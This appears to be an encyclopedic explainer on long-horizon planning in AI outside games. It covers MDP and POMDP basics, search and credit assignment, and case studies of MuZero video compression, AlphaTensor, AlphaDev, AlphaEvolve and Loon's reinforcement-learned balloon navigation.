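# Long-horizon planning and sequential decision-making in AI systems outside games

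## What long-horizon planning is, and what games provide that other settings lack

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions whose value depends on many later actions. It is part of the study of sequential decision-making, which covers any problem where a person or machine acts, sees what happens and acts again. For example, a chess player might give up a pawn for an attack fifteen moves away, or a doctor might prescribe a drug whose effect will show in three months.

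AI researchers came to long-horizon planning largely through board games. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a program could play chess by searching a tree of possible moves. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016. Engineers have since tried to apply the same methods to robots, factories, hospitals and software, but progress there has been slower.

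### An office move as a decision problem

Suppose a manager has twelve weeks to move a firm of forty people into a new building. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the lease dates, what the staff have packed, whether the internet line works and how far behind the installer is. An *action* is one thing the manager can do, such as ordering the line, booking the van or giving notice to the old landlord. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here it is the money and working days lost, counted as a negative. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the manager has observed to the next action, such as "if the internet line has no installation date by week six, rent a mobile connection".

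The *horizon* is the number of dependent actions the task needs from start to finish. In a move to new premises, for example, booking the van depends on having a slot in the goods lift, which depends on the new landlord's signature, which depends on proof of insurance, and so on through perhaps sixty actions. Calendar time does not count towards the horizon, so waiting six weeks for an installer is still one action.

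Much of the state is hidden from the manager. The installer has not mentioned a backlog, and one team has quietly decided to work from home. This is *partial observability*, where the decision-maker sees only part of the state and must infer or remember the rest.

An *agent* is any system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts. An agent need not plan. A thermostat, for example, has a policy but doesn't predict what its actions will do. *Planning* means working out the consequences of actions before taking them, which requires a way to predict those consequences. The predictor is called a *simulator* if people wrote it as a program and a *world model* if the system learned it from data.

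### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Google and DeepMind, use the usual five parts:

- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of actions
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
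- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- γ (gamma), a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are

"Markov" means that the state contains all the information needed to predict the next state. If the installer's punctuality depends on last month's unpaid invoice, the state must include that invoice.

The discount factor, γ, has a large effect on long tasks. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and at γ = 0.9 it keeps less than 0.01 per cent. Engineers choose γ and can set it too low for the task's horizon, in which case the system gives late consequences almost no weight.

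Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The central tool is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s), the *value* of state s, is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from s onwards. r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in that state. The sum weights the value of each possible next state s′ by its probability, which gives the expected value of the next state. γ discounts that expected value by one step, and "max over a" picks the action with the largest total. V appears on both sides because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it.

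Some invented figures, in thousands of pounds, illustrate the equation. A late internet line would cost the firm 20. Ordering from the reliable provider now costs 1 and leaves a 10 per cent chance of lateness. Waiting a week for a cheaper quote costs nothing now and leaves a 40 per cent chance. With γ at 1, as suits a short project, ordering now is worth −1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −3, and waiting is worth 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting has the better immediate reward, but ordering now is worth more because the second half of the equation counts the expected loss from a late line.

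If the manager knew V exactly, looking one step ahead would always be enough, because V already accounts for everything after that. But V is hard to compute exactly, since even backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, far too many to work through one by one. Practical systems therefore approximate it.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function O(a, s, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s (Sutton and Barto, *Partial Observability*). In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought techniques for POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence.

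In a POMDP the agent does not know the state, so it acts on a *belief*, a probability for each state the world might be in, and revises the belief after each observation. Suppose the manager puts the chance of a late line at 10 per cent. Installers on schedule miss one survey appointment in five, and installers running late miss four in five. If the engineer misses the appointment, the chance of a late line rises to (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31 per cent. A telephone call that moves no furniture can be the best action because it reduces the manager's uncertainty.

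But the number of probabilities in a belief state grows quickly. Thirty hidden yes-or-no facts make over a billion possible states, each needing its own probability. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller call a full belief state intractable for large problems and use approximate ones instead. Many learning systems give the policy some history instead of an explicit belief state. DQN, a DeepMind program that plays Atari video games, receives the last four screen images together because one image cannot show which way a ball is moving. Others use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next.

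### Horizon, context length and memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for agents built on language models, which are programs that generate text one token, or text fragment, at a time. It found that the literature also conflates three separate properties: horizon, context length and memory. Horizon belongs to the task. Context length belongs to the model and is the number of tokens it can attend to at once. Memory belongs to the whole system and concerns whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

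Context length, horizon and memory can each be large while the others are small. Answering one question about a 400-page lease needs a long context but a horizon of only about one step. The office move has a long horizon, but a system could manage it with a short context by keeping a list of finished and outstanding tasks, though it might leave something important off the list. An assistant that recalls the firm's favourite removal company from the last move has memory, but may never have handled a long task.

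Much of this depends on the *harness*, the software around a language model that runs its action loop, tools, memory and retries. Chen and colleagues write that the harness is often what limits how long a task an agent can finish. They also list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as an open measurement problem, so "often" is for now a judgement rather than a measurement.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the confusingly similar term *time horizon* to describe a system rather than a task. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A task with a longer horizon in the ordinary sense does not necessarily take a person longer. Someone may need ten minutes for a hundred routine clicks but all day for a single well-chosen line of code.

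### Why looking ahead is expensive

*Search* means comparing many possible action sequences, usually laid out as a branching tree, in order to choose one. With b choices at each of d steps, there are bᵈ sequences. The office manager, with five options a week for twelve weeks, has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible plans. Chess has about 35 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 80 moves, so the number of sequences has 124 digits. Go has about 250 choices at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so the number has 360 digits.

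Chance adds more branches to the tree. If each of the manager's actions could have three outcomes, there would be 15¹² possible paths through the twelve weeks, or roughly 130 trillion.

AlphaGo got round this with two neural networks. One supplied a value estimate, an approximation of V: the search could stop after some moves and score the position it had reached, with no need to play on to the end. The other supplied a policy prior, which gives each legal move a probability of being worth considering, so that the search spent its time on plausible moves. The effect on the office move is easy to compute. Looking three weeks ahead and then estimating leaves 5³ = 125 plans. Keeping only the two most sensible options each week leaves eight. (AlphaGo was less brutal than that. Its search visited likely moves more often and could still give an unlikely one a look.)

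Both shortcuts depend on experience. A value estimate can be badly wrong about positions unlike any in its training, and a prior can steer the search away from the one unusual move that works. The search also requires a way to predict the result of each move, which in Go means applying the rules. DeepMind's later program MuZero instead made these predictions with a learned world model.

### One result for sixty decisions

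Now suppose the manager gets no score until Monday, when the firm reopens and the telephones don't work. Any of the manager's sixty decisions could have caused the failure. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of many earlier actions caused a late success or failure.

*Reinforcement learning*, the training of a policy by trial and error on a reward signal, assigns credit crudely. It gives every action in a run equal credit if the run ended well and equal blame if it ended badly. Any single run is misleading, because lost games contain good moves. Over many thousands of runs the errors average out, since good moves turn up more often in games that end in a win. A Go program can play that many games against itself, but a firm relocates perhaps once in ten years, too rarely for the errors to average out.

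A value estimate helps here too. The learner can subtract its estimate before a step from the reward plus the discounted estimate after it, r + γV(s′) − V(s). When the engineer missed the appointment, the expected cost of a late line rose from 2 (10 per cent of 20) to about 6. The learner can detect that loss the same day, weeks before anyone needs a telephone. The comparison shows when things went wrong, but not whether the manager was at fault, because the manager may have chosen well and been unlucky. To separate luck from judgement, the learner must also estimate what the other options would have brought.

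In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how delays affect two leading algorithms on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a simple two-legged body, a four-legged one and a humanoid. They delayed actions or observations by up to 20 time steps, and rewards by up to 100. Delayed rewards did less damage than delayed actions or observations. On most tasks, performance fell significantly only when rewards were about 100 steps late, though on the humanoid it fell quickly. This is weaker evidence about long tasks than it sounds, because every step still earned its own reward, which gives an algorithm much more information than a single reward at the end.

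Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the horizon grows, both in training language-model agents and in testing them. Researchers respond by scoring intermediate steps, but an agent may then earn points without reaching its goal, as a chess program rewarded for captures may win pieces and lose the game. *The Horizon Gap* warns that if the step scores used in training and testing are based on the same mistaken idea of progress, the tests will not reveal the mistake.

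### What Go and chess supply

Games give researchers "fast, cheap, and controlled environments", in the words of *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026). For Go and chess, that convenience comes down to six conditions:

- **Known rules.** A program can compute which moves are legal and exactly what each one does.
- **Cheap, exact simulation.** A board in computer memory behaves precisely as a wooden one does, and much faster.
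- **Free restarts.** A lost game costs nothing. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network on 30 million games of self-play.
- **A clear score.** Nobody disputes who won.
- **A fixed action set.** Every possible move is on a list before play begins.
- **A stable world.** The knight moves the same way in the millionth game as in the first.

Chess and Go also hide nothing, since both players see the whole board.

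Some items on this list depend on human work. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, needs hand-designed input and output layers, which encode the board and the available moves. In general game playing, a research contest, one program must play any game from a written description. These programs generate the layers automatically, but people still supply the rules.

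Some games meet these conditions better than others. Slay the Spire is a commercial card game with shuffled decks and long runs in which early choices shape late fights. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes SpireBench, a test of language models on this game by Lowe and Keemink, who consistently renamed every term in it to see how far the models relied on prior knowledge. The models' performance did depend partly on such knowledge. Even in a game, frontier models that matched the average human player fell behind experts as runs lengthened. It is hard to tell from that result whether the experts planned better or simply knew the game better.

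Some work outside games is much like a game. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an article on a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues, reports their argument that programming has clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from testing. On that view, which of the six conditions a task meets matters much more than whether people call it a game.

### Where the conditions fail

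The 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried to explain why reinforcement learning had done so well in simulated settings and spread so slowly elsewhere. It named nine challenges, which the 2020 paper put in this order:

1. learning on the live system from few samples
2. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
3. very large sets of states and actions
4. constraints that the system should never or rarely violate
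5. partial observability and drift
6. rewards with several aims, or badly specified ones
7. the need to act quickly
8. learning from fixed logs of someone else's decisions
9. operators who want explanations

Known rules and exact simulation usually occur together, and settings outside games usually lack both. According to the 2019 paper, a data centre's cooling plant is too complex to model properly, and a robot arm that must assemble arbitrary objects would need a new model for each. The search methods described on the previous pages then have no reliable model to search. NYU makes the same point about planning programs, which depend on fast and accurate simulation that is not available at scale in the real world.

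Without a simulator, the system has to learn on the real thing, where restarts cost money or are impossible. There is often only one plant or one patient. A single control step can last from an hour to several months, and the results of a drug therapy may take months to appear. Exploration, which means deliberately trying untested actions, has real consequences. Learning from old logs avoids that danger, but competent operators rarely break safety limits, so their logs contain very few examples of what to avoid. Researchers can write the limits in explicitly by using a constrained MDP, in which the system maximises reward subject to a ceiling on each kind of cost. This works only for limits that someone has stated, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often take safety limits for granted and never specify them.

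The office manager knows the difficulty. Notice on the old lease, once given, stays given.

Scores are seldom clear either. The owner of a recommendation system wants engagement, revenue, diversity and fairness, and has to decide how much of one to trade for another. An average score can also hide poor results for the users the system serves worst. Such a system may choose among millions or even billions of items, but the number of actions alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues judge millions of related actions much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones. Open-ended work is harder still because nobody can list all the possible actions in advance. For example, a list of actions for an office move would probably omit borrowing a meeting room from the accountants downstairs.

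The environment also changes while the system is learning. Pumps lose efficiency, joints wear, and sensors fail. Some variables, such as a customer's mood, can't be measured directly. Changes the system can't observe appear in its data as noise, or as rules that no longer hold. A recommendation system also has only milliseconds to answer, so it can't spend minutes on search as a Go program can.

These obstacles exist, but how much they matter is harder to establish. In the 2020 experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined several of them and found that leading algorithms failed quickly even when each disturbance was mild. Yet when they added meaningless variables to the state, the algorithms still reached their best performance on three of the four tasks. Every run also took place in a simulator, over 30,000 episodes, with the free restarts that the first challenge on the list rules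 out. The experiments measure how sensitive two algorithms were to each disturbance, not how often they would fail in real plants or hospitals.

The list also predates current language-model agents. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues were considering systems that learn a task from its reward signal. A language model trained on thousands of written accounts of office moves starts with rough information about what goes wrong in them, so it may need far fewer trials. It still cannot observe the installer's backlog or withdraw the notice on the lease.

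It is unclear why planning systems have had limited success outside games, or in some settings whether their success has been limited at all. Missing simulators and the serious consequences of mistakes may explain most of it. Small error rates per step may also accumulate until long tasks fail (compounding error), even when the rules are perfectly known. Another open question is how much the systems of 2025 and 2026 have changed this, and whether they did so by planning better or by working in settings where more of the six conditions hold. Some systems have a self-model, an internal predictor of their own body, behaviour or abilities, and some reason about their own code and whether to change it. We don't yet know whether systems can plan about themselves in these ways, or whether doing so is useful.

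## MuZero applied to video compression and algorithm design

MuZero, the DeepMind program that plans with a learned world model, seems better suited to work outside games than AlphaGo was, because its search doesn't need to be given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested it on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. In 2022 DeepMind announced MuZero's first practical use, compressing videos for YouTube.

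### How MuZero chooses an action

MuZero uses three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state. For Atari the observations are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
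- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value estimate.

Together they let the program follow a line of play without touching the real game. It does so through Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree one position at a time. Each round of growth, or simulation, starts at the present position and moves down the tree, taking at every point the action with the highest score on this formula:

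Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × [√ΣN ÷ (1 + N(s, a))] × [c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1) ÷ c₂)]

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a in state s, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the prior probability from f. N(s, a) is the number of visits to that action, and ΣN is the total for all actions from s. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so in a search of 800 simulations the last bracket stays between 1.25 and 1.3.

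Suppose the search has made 100 visits from some position. Action A has an average result of 0.6, a prior of 0.5 and 80 visits, which gives it a score of about 0.68. Action B has an average of 0.4 and a prior of 0.1, but with only 3 visits it scores about 0.71, so the next simulation tries B. If B turns out badly again, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to A.

When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not tried, g computes the new hidden state and reward, and f supplies a prior and a value. The program then adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value at the end, and updates the averages back along the path. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, it chooses an action to take, favouring those with the most visits.

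### Training on rewards, values and policies

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a moment from a stored game, applies h, and then applies g five times using the actions that really followed. At each step it compares its predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ over k = 0 to 5 of [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + a penalty on large network weights

The reward target is the reward the game gave. The value target is the final result in a board game, and in Atari it is the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave each action. Training on this last target improves the policy because the search usually produces a slightly better policy than the prior. The prior learns to match it, and the next search starts from the improved prior.

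The loss doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the next screen, so a model of an Atari game can leave out the colour of the sky if it doesn't affect the score.

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to compute the result of each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search does not use the rules for any of these, although the real game still enforces them and provides the list of legal moves at the root of the search tree. Like AlphaZero, MuZero needs a clear score and an enormous amount of easily generated experience. Its main Atari agents each used 20 billion frames, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. Another version reran searches on old games and used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 2,041 per cent for the main version.

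In Go, planning with MuZero's learned model worked almost as well as planning with the real rules. In a DeepMind article, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) reported that MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo rating points when search time rose from 0.1 to 50 seconds a move, about as much as AlphaZero gained with a perfect simulator. In Atari games the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

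### Rate control in VP9

VP9 is a video format that YouTube uses, and libvpx is the open-source program that encodes it. For each frame, the encoder must choose a quantisation parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255. A low QP preserves more detail but uses more bits. The choices depend on one another because the total number of bits is limited, so bits used on a simple scene early in the video are not available for a complex one later. Some frames also serve as references for others, so their quality affects those frames too.

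Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, treated this as a constrained MDP:

- The state includes statistics on every frame from a first pass through the video, the size and quality of the frames encoded so far, the type of the next frame and the target bitrate.
- The action is the QP for the next frame.
- The reward is the quality of the finished video, and zero before that.
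- The constraint is that the bitrate must not exceed the target, which ranged from 256 to 768 kilobits per second.

The quality measure was peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ the mean squared error between the original and the copy). The discount factor was 1.

A five-second clip at 30 frames per second needs about 150 decisions, so there are 256¹⁵⁰ possible sequences. That number has 362 digits and is slightly larger than the one for Go. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of encoding, because QPs of 120 and 121 do nearly the same thing, whereas moving a Go stone by one point can lose the game. The program also has data from the first pass about a scene change at frame 140 before it encodes frame 1.

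Scoring the agent was harder. A common way to handle a constraint is to subtract a penalty for each unit of excess, but the right penalty varies with the video and bitrate. When Mandhane and colleagues tried this method, their agent needed 256 per cent more bits than libvpx for the same PSNR and came within 5 per cent of the target in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

The researchers replaced the penalty with *self-competition*. For every pair of clip and target bitrate, the system keeps a moving average of its past quality, measured by PSNR, and overshoot. Each new attempt is compared with that average. If either exceeds the target, the one with the smaller overshoot wins. Otherwise, the one with the higher PSNR wins. The agent gets +1 for beating its own average and −1 for losing to it. For example, suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and past attempts averaged 505 kilobits per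 second with a PSNR of 38.0. A new attempt at 510 kilobits per second with a PSNR of 38.2 wins. An attempt at 530 kilobits per second with a PSNR of 39.0 loses because it exceeds the target, despite its higher PSNR.

Training used 20,000 clips, five target bitrates and 200 simulations per decision. It took 15 hours, with 3,000 processor cores running the encoder, and produced 400 million encoded frames. At 150 frames per clip, that is about 27 attempts at each combination of clip and target bitrate.

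### What the video agent saved

Mandhane and colleagues tested the agent, MuZero-RC, on 3,062 five-second clips at nine bitrates each. An "augmented" version was also rewarded for using fewer bits when it could not improve picture quality.

| | libvpx | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal PSNR | baseline | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bits saved at equal SSIM | baseline | 3.68% | 5.11% |
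| Bits saved at equal VMAF | baseline | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Encodings over the target | 64.00% | 20.34% | 16.10% |
| Encodings over by more than 5% | 6.13% | 2.04% | 2.25% |
| Encodings within 5% of the target | 71.34% | 84.14% | 70.12% |

SSIM and VMAF are designed to follow human perception more closely than PSNR does. The saving almost disappears on VMAF, as expected, since the agent trained on PSNR. This matters if the aim is to please viewers. The agent's control of the bitrate is more impressive. In one clip it held back bits from the first 140 frames for a scene change near the end, where libvpx had run out of its bit budget.

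Mandhane and colleagues did not test a similar learner without a world model, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from planning and how much from replacing hand-written rules with training.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported that the system reduced bitrate by an average of 4 per cent on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, an undated page, describes the work as continuing but gives no newer figure. Both are the company's own accounts. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2022) that the project was "one tiny step into the real world".

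### What planning contributed

Mandhane and colleagues used tree search during training but switched it off for their tests, because an encoder cannot spend long on each frame. In the tests, the agent chose the QP with the highest probability under its policy.

That is less odd than it sounds. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already removed planning from different parts of MuZero to see what it contributed. They used eight tasks: three simulated control problems, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They set the score of an untrained policy at 0 and that of full MuZero at 100. The median results were:

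- 46.7 with only one step of lookahead, used to compute training targets
- 68.5 with full search for the training targets
- 66.7 with full search for choosing actions during training, but not for the targets
- 90.3 with full search for both
- 100 with full search at test time as well

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training, when it gave the policy better examples to copy and better games to learn from. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Performance on both depended heavily on search at test time.

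In most tasks, agents that looked only two steps ahead during training did about as well as those that searched deeper, and they did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular tests of planning may not require much planning. If so, success on them is poor evidence that a method can handle a long task.

Replacing the learned model with the true simulator at test time produced a median gain of only about two percentage points. Performance collapsed when the tree search was replaced with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. This happened even with the true simulator, because the value estimates were unreliable for actions that the agent seldom took.

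### How the learned model fails

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined MuZero's world model more directly in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 80 agents on three tasks with no randomness and no hidden information: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

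The model's predictions were accurate a step or two ahead. Errors grew over longer sequences of actions, even when the agent followed its usual behaviour, and were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the agents learned later. This limits planning where it would be most useful, because searching for longer won't find a better strategy if the model gives that strategy the wrong value.

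He and colleagues then replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Besides saving time, the policy prior evidently keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

This test was severe because He and colleagues had also removed the value network and estimated the value of positions by playing random actions, planning up to 128 steps ahead with models trained on sequences of five or ten. Complete MuZero agents, which kept their value networks, did substantially better with search than without it on all three tasks. The model is therefore good enough to refine what an agent already does, but it is a much weaker basis for finding a new strategy without trying it in the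 world, which is what a factory or hospital would most want from a world model.

### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested how well MuZero performs in unfamiliar situations. They first used Procgen, 16 video games with automatically generated levels. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero averaged 0.50 on new levels, on a scale where 1 is the maximum score. A similar agent without a world model scored 0.36. When that agent also learned a world model, but still did no search, its score rose to 0.45, so much of MuZero's advantage came from what the network learned by making predictions.

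The researchers then tested MuZero on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, in which the test tasks have different goals from the training tasks. With ten training tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time on those tasks and 26.5 per cent on new ones. With 45 training tasks, it succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time on those and 17.7 per cent on new ones. The agent without a world model did worse on new tasks, succeeding 6.8 per cent of the time with ten training tasks and 10.8 per cent with 45.

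Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop. The model may leave out features of the world that the training tasks did not reward. But the agent also has to discover the new goal, and a perfect model of how objects move would not reveal whether to push a block or pick it up. The low scores therefore don't show how much of the failure is due to the model.

There is better evidence that rewards, values and policies alone are too little to learn from. On Procgen, also training MuZero to predict its own future hidden states raised its score from 0.50 to 0.64. Mandhane and colleagues trained the video agent to predict the size and quality of each encoded frame, and found this crucial for learning how the encoder behaves. On new Meta-World tasks, however, extra training targets like these brought no clear benefit.

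### Algorithm design as a single-player game

A program that searches for algorithms can compute the effect of every step exactly, so it can avoid relying on a faulty world model. DeepMind's AlphaTensor therefore builds on AlphaZero, which uses known rules. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) used AlphaTensor to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing depends.

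The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Programmers can apply such a method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix.

AlphaTensor's game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers, T, that records which products belong in which part of the answer. Each move specifies one multiplication: a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix, times a weighted sum of entries from the second, with a third set of weights for adding the product to the answer. The program subtracts that move's contribution from the array. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct algorithm:

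T = Σ over r = 1 to R of u_r ⊗ v_r ⊗ w_r

Here u, v and w are the three lists of weights, ⊗ combines them into an array, and R is the number of multiplications. Each move subtracts a point, so the smallest R gives the best score. For 4×4 matrices, the three lists contain 48 weights in total. If each weight can be any whole number from −2 to 2, there are about 3.6 × 10³³ possible moves at every turn, compared with about 250 in Go, so the search can only consider a sample of them.

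According to DeepMind (2022), AlphaTensor began with no knowledge of existing algorithms, rediscovered Strassen's and went on to find faster ones. Multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix takes 100 multiplications with the standard method, 80 with the best human one and 76 with AlphaTensor's, according to the software company Weights & Biases. Fewer multiplications don't always make an algorithm faster, because additions and moving data also take time. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also rewarded speed on particular chips, and the trade publication ActuIA reports gains of 10 to 20 per cent over common algorithms for large matrices. Communications of the ACM still judged the results "more theoretical than practical at this point".

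AlphaDev, which DeepMind announced in 2023, applied the same idea to sorting. Each move adds one processor instruction to a program, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts its test inputs correctly and how fast it runs. AlphaDev found a 17-instruction routine for sorting three numbers, one instruction shorter than the human benchmark. Engineers added its sorting routines to a widely used C++ library. DeepMind claims on an undated page that the sorting, hashing and matrix algorithms found by versions of AlphaZero run trillions of times a day.

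AlphaEvolve (2025) replaced the step-by-step game with changes to whole programs. A language model proposes the changes, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each resulting program, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Users no longer have to define a board and legal moves, but they must still write the evaluator, so the method suits problems where a computer can check an answer quickly.

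### Problems remade as games

One could dismiss all these successes because engineers had first turned the problems into games. DeepMind describes self-competition as a way to convert the goals of video compression into a win-or-loss signal, and Fortune called the result a "gamelike environment". AlphaTensor's problem was literally formulated as a game.

Video compression already had most of the conditions that games supply, although the researchers had to construct the score. The encoder was software with a fixed list of settings, and anyone could rerun it without risk. The task was harder than Go in one way because, as DeepMind points out, a board game usually has a single known environment, while YouTube constantly receives new videos. MuZero-RC saved bits on clips it had never encountered, just as MuZero handled new Procgen levels. MuZero-RC had thousands of varied examples to learn from,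 and the goal stayed the same.

Reformulating a problem can provide a score or a list of actions, but it can't make attempts easy to repeat, as they were for MuZero-RC, which compressed each training clip dozens of times.

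## Reinforcement learning for balloon navigation and fusion plasma

Nobody can replay a day of stratospheric wind, and a fusion reactor is too expensive to use for millions of practice runs, so two teams each trained a policy in a simulator and then let it control real hardware. Loon, an Alphabet company that used balloons to provide internet access, worked with Google AI, and DeepMind worked with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. Both controllers take many more actions than a Go player makes moves, but they don't necessarily have to look further ahead.

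### Steering a balloon by changing height

A Loon balloon drifts with the wind at heights of roughly 15 to 20 kilometres and can steer only by rising or sinking into a different wind. Pumping in outside air makes it heavier, so it sinks, and letting air out makes it rise. Letting air out takes almost no energy, according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator of these balloons. Pumping air in drains the batteries, which solar panels can recharge only by day.

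The task, called station-keeping, is to stay within 50 kilometres of a point on the ground. If the wind at one height carries the balloon east, the controller looks for a height where the wind blows west. But the balloon can measure the wind only where it is and where it has just been. Elsewhere it depends on forecasts. Forecast wind directions are occasionally off by as much as 180 degrees, according to the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *RLHAB*, a guide to another balloon simulator.

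The decision problem has these parts:

- The observations are the balloon's own condition, including its battery charge, and the estimated wind at each height it can reach. A Gaussian process, a statistical method, corrects the forecast with recent measurements and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.
- The actions are to rise, sink or do nothing.
- The reward is highest inside the 50-kilometre radius and falls exponentially with distance outside it. A further term discourages unsafe use of power.

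In the public simulator, the controller chooses one of three actions every three minutes, or 960 times in two days, so there are 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences, a number with 459 digits. Loon's chief technology officer, Candido (2020), wrote in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that treating navigation as a search problem gave poor solutions even after heavy pruning.

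### Training on simulated winds

Loon used Q-learning instead. A neural network learns Q(s, a), the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation with the first action fixed. After each simulated step, the learner adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the equation's two sides. Loon's version was distributional, meaning it learned the spread of possible totals as well as their average. The same climb can lead to a high or low total, depending on wind that the forecast missed.

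*Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the training winds came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European weather centre ECMWF. The team added random noise to these winds to expose the policy to a wider range of plausible conditions. Training took tens of millions of simulated flight hours, or more than a thousand years. A separate safety layer prevented the trained policy from taking dangerous actions.

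The policy did no search in flight. Candido points out that the heavy computation took place before launch, and the controller then needed only one pass through the network for each decision, which took little computation. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, describe the policy as able to "plan ahead", but strictly speaking it reacts to each observation with responses learned in training.

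### Flights over Peru and the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with a learned controller over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker, the controller its engineers had refined over many years. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout the test. Candido acknowledged that one pair of balloons is weak evidence, so Loon ran a larger test over the equatorial Pacific, where StationSeeker was known to perform very well.

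That test lasted 39 days. A later version of the policy, Perciatelli44, controlled a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours, or about three balloons in the air at a time. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. Marc Bellemare and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2020, and Loon adopted learned control in its normal operations before closing in 2021.

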